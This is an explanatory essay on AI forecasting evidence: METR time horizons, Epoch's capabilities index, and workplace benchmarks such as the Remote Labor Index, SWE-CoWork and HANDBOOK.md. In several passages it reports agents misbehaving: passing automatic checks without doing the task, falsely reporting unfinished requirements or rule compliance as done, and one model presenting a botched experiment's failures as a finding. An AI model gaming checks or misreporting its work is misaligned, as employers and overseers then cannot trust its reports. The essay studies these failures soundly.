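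Accurate forecasts of AI benchmark scores don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to forecast higher benchmark scores. But some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put AGI decades away, because they doubt that the scores are a good guide to real work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, and Epoch AI cites this as a crucial difference between him and Lifland.

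Forecasters badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability and how much customers would pay for AI. This favours people who expect AI to take over research soon, since much of that work is mathematics and programming. But according to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026. That result favours people who doubt that remote workers are about to lose their jobs, although it may reflect slow adoption as much as AI's limited ability. Lifland and Erdil could agree on every benchmark score for 2027 and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, until someone tests how many whole jobs AI can keep doing.

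## Trends in benchmark scores and in the length of tasks AI can finish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks go out of date quickly, because once AI gets nearly everything right, the score can't show further progress. Forecasters who want a trend over several years therefore use measures that take longer to reach their limit. These include METR's time horizon, which measures AI's ability by how long humans take to do the tasks it can finish, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

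### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

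The AI then attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers look for attempts that passed the automatic check without doing the task properly, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

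The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong), which implies that b is about 0.8. If the curve held up to 99%, GPT-5 would reach that success rate only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

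A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person. The AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as separate one-hour tasks, because they could be divided among a thousand people. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what came before. Some remote jobs consist mostly of short, separate tasks, so an AI might not need a month-long horizon to do a month of that work.

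### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. In January 2026, METR expanded the original test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

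| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

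Part of the speedup came from changing the set of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper.

METR's newest measurements, from November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

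This was a fair test of the faster trend. From Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, doubling every 131 days would give about 37 hours a year later, while doubling every seven months would give about 19. The result was around 40. The close match with the faster trend is partly luck, since METR had changed the tasks again, but the seven-month trend was clearly too slow. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had leaned towards the slower trend in January 2026. She guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

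The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would move any predicted date by about five months. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

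However, doubling the time horizon may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons crossed the easier range between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably made progress in those two years look faster than it was. But growth didn't slow afterwards, even though each doubling had become harder, so this finding gives little support to the view that the trend will fade.

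### Extrapolating to a month of work

In March 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times from 16 hours to reach it. If it doubles every four months, that would take about 14 months, until May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would take about 24 months, until March 2028.

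The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times that estimate. If the uncertainty about Mythos Preview was proportionally as wide, its horizon was between 7 and 88 hours. Its success rate matters even more to an employer, who may not want an AI that fails half the time on tasks that long. The longest horizon METR measured that spring at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours.

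| Starting point in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 7 hours (50%, low end) | 4.6 | 18 months | 32 months |
| 88 hours (50%, high end) | 0.9 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |

The November measurements have made the high end implausible, because it implied that AI would reach month-long tasks by September. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a month around the middle of 2027 at the latest rate, or in early 2028 at the old one. On the figures in the table, the 80% horizon would reach a month between early 2028 and mid-2029. Forecasters who say "month-long tasks by 2027" and those who say "by 2029" may therefore be using the same data but requiring different levels of reliability.

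### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built its index to compare models that haven't all been tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the benchmark scores. This puts a new model tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale as an old one tested only on easy ones, provided that enough models in between were tested on both kinds. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150.

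In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on November 9. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. That is faster than the trend, though any comparison that ends on a record release exaggerates the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found progress on Anthropic's own version of the index to be roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

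Points on the index have no natural unit, so they are harder for an employer to interpret than hours of human work. A ten-point gap might separate two models that are equally useless for a particular job, or a model that can do the job from one that can't. The index is good for ranking models and noticing changes in the pace of progress, but not for predicting what a model that scored 200 could do in an office.

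### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A loop in which AI improves AI should make the trend bend upwards, so such a bend would matter a great deal to the self-improvement claim. But with only a handful of points, it's easy to see a bend that isn't real. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested for one by checking which curves predicted models that had not yet appeared.

They fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined score for mathematics, and a score for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The slowest curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date and so represents a singularity. Another consisted of two separate straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for all other models.

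The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, and recorded the error. They repeated this, adding one data point at a time, until the data ran out. A very flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so testing on later data gives it no unfair advantage. The researchers also prepared the data in four different ways and checked whether dropping a few points changed which curve predicted best.

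Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of straight lines did best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting AI companies haven't focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

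This is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but weak evidence that AI is improving itself. A new training method introduced by people is enough to explain the two straight lines, and in early 2025 AI was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. For individual measures, several continuously accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. These curves differ enormously by 2028, so the test can't show whether AI will keep improving at its new speed or keep accelerating.

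### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are easier to specify than most paid work, and critics doubt that success on them carries over to such work. A result in METR's *Notes* supports the critics. In March 2026, METR researchers found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. A change can work and still be badly written or miss what the maintainers wanted.

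METR's November tasks were partly a response to this complaint. In one, AI had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, AI scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job, so the results suggest that AI could get very good at programming while people still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

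Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using AI companies' data about their own work. He calculates that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real tasks inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the best AI of September 2026, he puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's real-world figure. That implies a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes.

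Naam's 26.7 hours is probably too high, because he inferred it from scores on Epoch AI's index rather than from METR's tasks. At the growth rate METR measured, its spring figure of 3.1 hours would have reached about 9 hours at most by September. That would still be about 45 times the real-world horizon. Some of the companies' real tasks may also be impossible. If 15% were, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its real-world horizon look very short. Naam's critics raised this objection and also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied.

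Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, performance on real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 20 months. The trend would still be useful for forecasting, with the predicted dates moved back by that much. Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's real-world horizon, which grew far more slowly than the benchmark horizon between June and October. If that continues, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecasts. Four months of data from one company is not enough to establish whether the gap is widening.

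Other kinds of work may follow the same trend from a lower level. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined fields including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth there but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several powers of ten across all economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon in an occupation were a hundred times shorter than in programming, it would be 6.6 doublings behind. That is a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly four years if it doubles every seven.

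### Too few long tasks, and training for the test

The January version of METR's test contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. Once AI can do nearly all the tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, so the fitted curve is partly a guess. By March the set was nearly saturated, as Cotra wrote, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

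The longer tasks that METR added in November help, but their lengths are estimates. Timing several experts on a month-long project would be slow and expensive, and some of them would fail. As horizons grow, the human completion times that made this measure attractive will increasingly be estimated rather than measured. If experts routinely overestimate how long big projects take, the trend will look faster than it is.

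AI companies can also train their models on tasks like those in popular benchmarks. Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, and notes that companies have targeted these areas because a computer can check the answers and reward the model for correct ones. This needn't involve cheating, but it means that the fastest-rising scores come from the kind of work that current training suits best.

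METR's change of tasks in January is some evidence that companies did not merely tune their models to the old tasks. If they had, the estimates for recent models should have fallen when METR added 73 others. Instead, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. But the added tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones, so these increases are only weak evidence about whether the models' skill extends to other work, such as sales.

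### If computing power grows more slowly

Time horizons and the computing power behind AI have both grown exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if the computing power stopped growing so fast. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too. A slowdown would then hurt twice, by limiting both the size of training runs and the discovery of better methods. Since both trends had been steady, the model reduces to a simple rule:

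growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast, and a doubling time of four months becomes eight.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training computation. The horizon rose with computation at a similar rate throughout, as it should if the rule holds, though it flattened somewhat at the highest levels of computation. They don't consider results from two families decisive.

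Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for AI to finish month-long tasks with 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the date is seven years later than a straight extrapolation gives. The delay is longer for 80% success because AI is further from that milestone when the slowdown begins.

Those dates are now too late to use as a baseline, because they were calculated from an initial doubling time of seven months. At the current rate, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% success in 2027, before the projected slowdown. It could still reach 80% success during the slowdown. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, gives another reason to expect slower growth. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, from a small share of their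 computing power. Once that share is large, they can't keep multiplying it. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026.

The model also can't be used to argue against self-improvement, because Whitfill and colleagues assumed from the start that computing power limits research and that extra researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. If AI systems doing research can find better algorithms without many more experiments, the model would fail just as AI starts to improve itself.

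### What the trends can say about a job

METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of a professional's work. METR times people who are new to the task, and they are slower than someone who has worked on the same project for years. An AI that can do what a freelancer does in the first eight hours on a project might do only what an experienced employee does in two or three.

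Working reliably for a whole month is also harder than doing one task reliably. If a job consists of 20 independent tasks a month and an AI succeeds at each 80% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of completing all 20. At 99% per task, the chance is 82%. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them or ask for help, and a score for separate tasks doesn't show whether an AI would. In Hong's tests on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, even the index's top two models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

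The trends are better evidence for the self-improvement claim than for the remote-worker claim, since AI research involves so much programming. They also provide a near-term test of the self-improvement forecasts. If the length of tasks AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, by November 2027 the best AI will have a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take people about 400 hours. At the earlier, slower rate, the figure would be about 130 hours. A result near 130, on tasks that METR had timed people doing, would mean the recent acceleration had ended and would count heavily against an intelligence explosion in 2027. A result near 400 would show only steady growth, while forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

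The gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real tasks matters most for forecasts about remote work. If the length of tasks AI can finish in METR's tests grew tenfold over the next year, but the length of real assignments that employees could safely hand over to it barely changed, the benchmark trend would no longer be a reason to expect AI to replace remote workers soon.

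## Tests of AI on the work of remote employees

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had already finished, most of them for paying clients. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work for an average of $41 each, added a few dozen projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking that each brief contained enough information to do the job.

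The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Each agent receives the written brief and the client's files, and produces the finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

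The best agent of October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six made up only 1.2% of the total price of all the projects, so they were mostly cheap ones. By July 2026 the best score had reached 16.1%, according to Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The main test set has some 230 projects, so chance could move a score like Fable 5.2's by about six points either way, which is too little to explain why it was about twice as high as the other two.

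This is some of the best evidence for the remote-worker claim. Clients had paid for the work before anyone thought of using it to test AI, and the researchers keep nearly all the projects private so that companies can't train models on them.

In 2025, 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% contained corrupted files and 15% were inconsistent, and some had several of these faults. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one drawing to the next. Many failures happened because the agents couldn't check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building design or playing a game. Fable 5.2 passes far more often, so its remaining failures may have other causes.

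Judges may miss mistakes in work that looks finished, and this matters more as AI improves. In the 2025 test, judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each project and agreed with each other 94% of the time. But nearly everything failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also have agreed 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex. If an engineering drawing looks finished but has a mistake that takes an hour to find, a judge working quickly may pass it, which would make the AI's score too high.

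Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve dealing with the client, working in a team, or waiting to see whether the work succeeds. An AI could therefore score 100% and still be a poor employee. The index is much better evidence about whether AI can replace contractors who do separate, clearly described projects.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

AI did far better on a test that OpenAI published the same month. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The researchers built the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and made 220 tasks public. Experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, and the models had been improving at a roughly steady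 rate.

AI could be near the experts' level on GDPval and pass only 2.5% of freelance projects because the two tests covered different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their index has much more design, audio and video work. In 2025, an office administrator might therefore have had more reason to worry about AI than an animator did.

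GDPval's tasks are also small parts of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do all the work of a profession.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

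In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models had to gather context and use tools, and that the researchers marked the results by the standard they apply to employees.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the four other models in Hong's November tests also fell short.

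The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. This mistake also counts against the claim that AI will soon improve itself, because an AI that does research by itself must be able to tell a discovery from the result of a badly designed experiment.

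Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the average score on the remaining tasks will understate how much of their work AI has taken over.

### Simulated companies

Researchers can use a simulated company to test agents' teamwork without risking a real firm's business. An early example is *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which gave agents 175 tasks in an imitation software company. The agents browsed the company's websites, wrote code and messaged colleagues played by other AI models. In a later version of the paper, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks by itself, though the tasks were clearly described.

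*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) used much vaguer instructions. Each of its 101 programming assignments starts with a brief handoff. The agent must get the rest from 26 simulated colleagues, who each know only part of it, and from records that sometimes conflict. Hidden tests then check the program. The two leading models passed about 63% of the hidden tests for the new work but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

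Vague instructions accounted for only part of the agents' failures. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start, their pass rates on the tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but they didn't complete more assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often failed to ask again. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

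Agents have similar trouble following company rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tested them on 65 routine tasks in fields such as finance, insurance and medical billing, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In 36.2% of its attempts, the best of 30 model configurations followed every rule that counted. Some agents broke a rule to comply with a plausible email request. Others ran a check the handbook required but ignored the result.

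Fable 5.2 did much better on ORGWorld, which tests AI on whole working days. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that the test covers 56 nine-hour days in simulated companies, each with 15 colleagues and a handbook of 29 documents. New tasks can arrive during the day. An AI passes a day only if it does everything required and nothing forbidden. Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

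If Fable 5.2 had the same chance of passing each day, it would pass every day of a five-day week only about 16% of the time. People also forget tasks and break rules, so how bad this is depends on how often a competent person would fail.

### Why the tests give different pictures

| Test | Work | What counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Projects a client would accept | 41.3% |
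| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Its own staff's tasks | Requirements met | 65% |
| SWE-CoWork | Programming from a brief handoff | Assignments fully completed | Under 8% |
| HANDBOOK.md | Office tasks under a long handbook | Attempts with every rule followed | 36.2% |
| ORGWorld | Simulated working days | Days with no failure | 69.6% |

Models score much higher when they get partial credit. The best models on SWE-CoWork passed 63% of the tests but completed under 8% of the assignments. In *ClawMark*, a test from April 2026 in which work continues over several simulated days, the highest score with partial credit was 75.8 out of 100, but no model fully completed more than 20% of the tasks. A partial score helps an employer judge how useful AI would be to someone who can finish the work, but the employer needs to know the share of assignments AI completes to judge whether it could replace that person.

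In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and AI research itself. It leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for studying self-improvement, but it makes GDPx a poor test of whether AI can do most remote jobs.

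Some of the scores are also out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November 2026, so Chen's July figure may be well below what Fable 5.2 could do.

Under strict marking, small mistakes also lower scores sharply. HANDBOOK.md has 824 criteria for 65 tasks, or about 13 per task. If an AI's mistakes were independent, it could meet each criterion about 92% of the time and still pass only 36% of the tasks.

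### Reliability over many steps

The same problem appears with much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, so the researchers could check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others in its group right.

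The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions, they averaged 86%. Some of that drop is expected, because an AI that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so AI probably fails less often on easy questions in general.

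Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions. Many remote jobs involve reading charts, drawings and screens. Weak vision would also make it harder for an agent to check a design before sending it to a client, which was a common problem on the Remote Labor Index in 2025.

Small error rates add up over the steps of one job, as they do over a month of separate tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the job, the chance of success is:

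0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

Real agents often do better than this because they can detect and correct mistakes. Suppose the AI detects 80% of its mistakes and redoes each of those steps once. A step then goes wrong only if the AI misses the mistake (0.02 × 0.2) or detects it and fails again (0.02 × 0.8 × 0.02). The total chance of error per step is about 0.43%, which raises the chance of completing all 50 steps to about 81%. If the AI detects only half its mistakes, the chance of completing them all is about 60%.

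This helps to explain why agents can finish very large software projects when they can run tests to find their errors. Much office work has no such tests. The false reports of finished work in SWE-CoWork suggest that agents often fail to notice their mistakes, or fail to report them. GPT-6 Astra's experiment at Epoch AI was a harder case, because the model noticed the missing answers but misunderstood why they were missing. An AI that has misunderstood what the client wants is likely to make the same mistake again when it redoes a step.

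Steady improvement on single steps can also lead to a sudden improvement on whole jobs. In the 50-step example without any correction, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99.5% raises the success rate for the job from 36% to 78%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 assessments by experienced workers to measure AI on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, and found mostly gradual, broad progress. Such progress is therefore compatible with Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI's economic value might jump when a drop-in worker arrives.

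### What a drop-in worker needs that the tests leave out

A new employee learns the job, makes sense of vague requests, gets on with colleagues, finds work without being told to, and remains responsible for the results months later. Tests published in 2026 cover several of these abilities, but only for short periods or in simplified form.

SWE-CoWork is a good test of how well AI handles vague instructions and gets information from colleagues. But its colleagues are simulated, and Xuan controls how they cooperate. Real colleagues may change their minds, confidently give a wrong answer or resent repeated questions.

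*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether an agent can work out what needs doing and then do it. The researchers generate a company with emails, chats, calendars and files, and put the agent in one employee's workspace. ORGWorld also tests part of this by adding events during the day.

Employees usually have several things to do at once, too. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes tests in which agents had to manage several tasks in a five-hour session, each with 10 to 30 interdependent steps. The agents' memory filled up, and they couldn't keep track of the details of all the active tasks. In ClawMark, agents performed worse after the first change outside their control.

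Learning on the job is harder to test, because the AI has to stay in the same company long enough for what it learns to be useful. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that TheAgentCompany creates or resets the environment for each task, so an agent that learns how the firm wants its invoices done gets no benefit from this in later tasks. *OfficeTown* (2026) simulates an office for six months, but its test tasks are separate cases with fixed files. They test whether an AI can do work from that office, but not whether it would have improved by working there for six months.

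None of these tests makes an AI responsible for its work over several months. An accountant who chooses the wrong method in March may have to notice odd figures in June, trace the problem and explain it to a manager. An agent that falsely reported following the handbook, as some did in Chen's test, would make such a mistake much harder to find and explain.

### A result that would show a drop-in worker exists

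The clearest proof would come from a trial in ordinary firms. Researchers could choose 200 remote vacancies at random from many employers, then fill half with people and half with a single AI system. The AI would get the same introduction to the job as the people hired, and do the work for at least six months.

The AI would count as a drop-in worker if managers wanted to keep it about as often as they kept the people, spent no more time supervising it than they spent supervising the people, and found its work better in the sixth month than in the first. The firms also couldn't reorganize the work around it or write new instructions for every task. If managers kept 85% of the people, chance could shift the difference between the two groups by about ten percentage points either way. A trial of this size could easily distinguish a replacement from a tool that managers wanted to keep only half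 the time.

The trial would also show which jobs the claim holds for. An AI that succeeded in customer support but failed in project management would be a drop-in worker for customer support. If AI passed 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index but managers in the trial still had to correct it every day, that would be strong evidence that skill at separate projects is not enough to replace remote employees.

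## What happens when workplaces use AI

Researchers know much more about firms that give AI tools to their staff than about firms that use AI in place of staff. Studies of staff using AI tools can't replace a trial in which AI takes over a worker's job. But if employers could already buy AI that does a remote worker's whole job, these studies should show some sign of it, because firms would produce more with the same number of people or the same amount with fewer.

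### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

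They completed 246 tasks, and took 19% longer on the ones where they could use AI. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers were generally good at telling which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect how long tasks took. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

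The programmers chose their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so writing more code with it couldn't by itself make them look more productive. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would have found a large gain.

Screen recordings showed the developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code, and Becker and colleagues said AI might well speed up work on small, new ones.

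### The follow-up, and the people who stayed away

METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the raw results pointed to a speedup. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to agree to work without AI.

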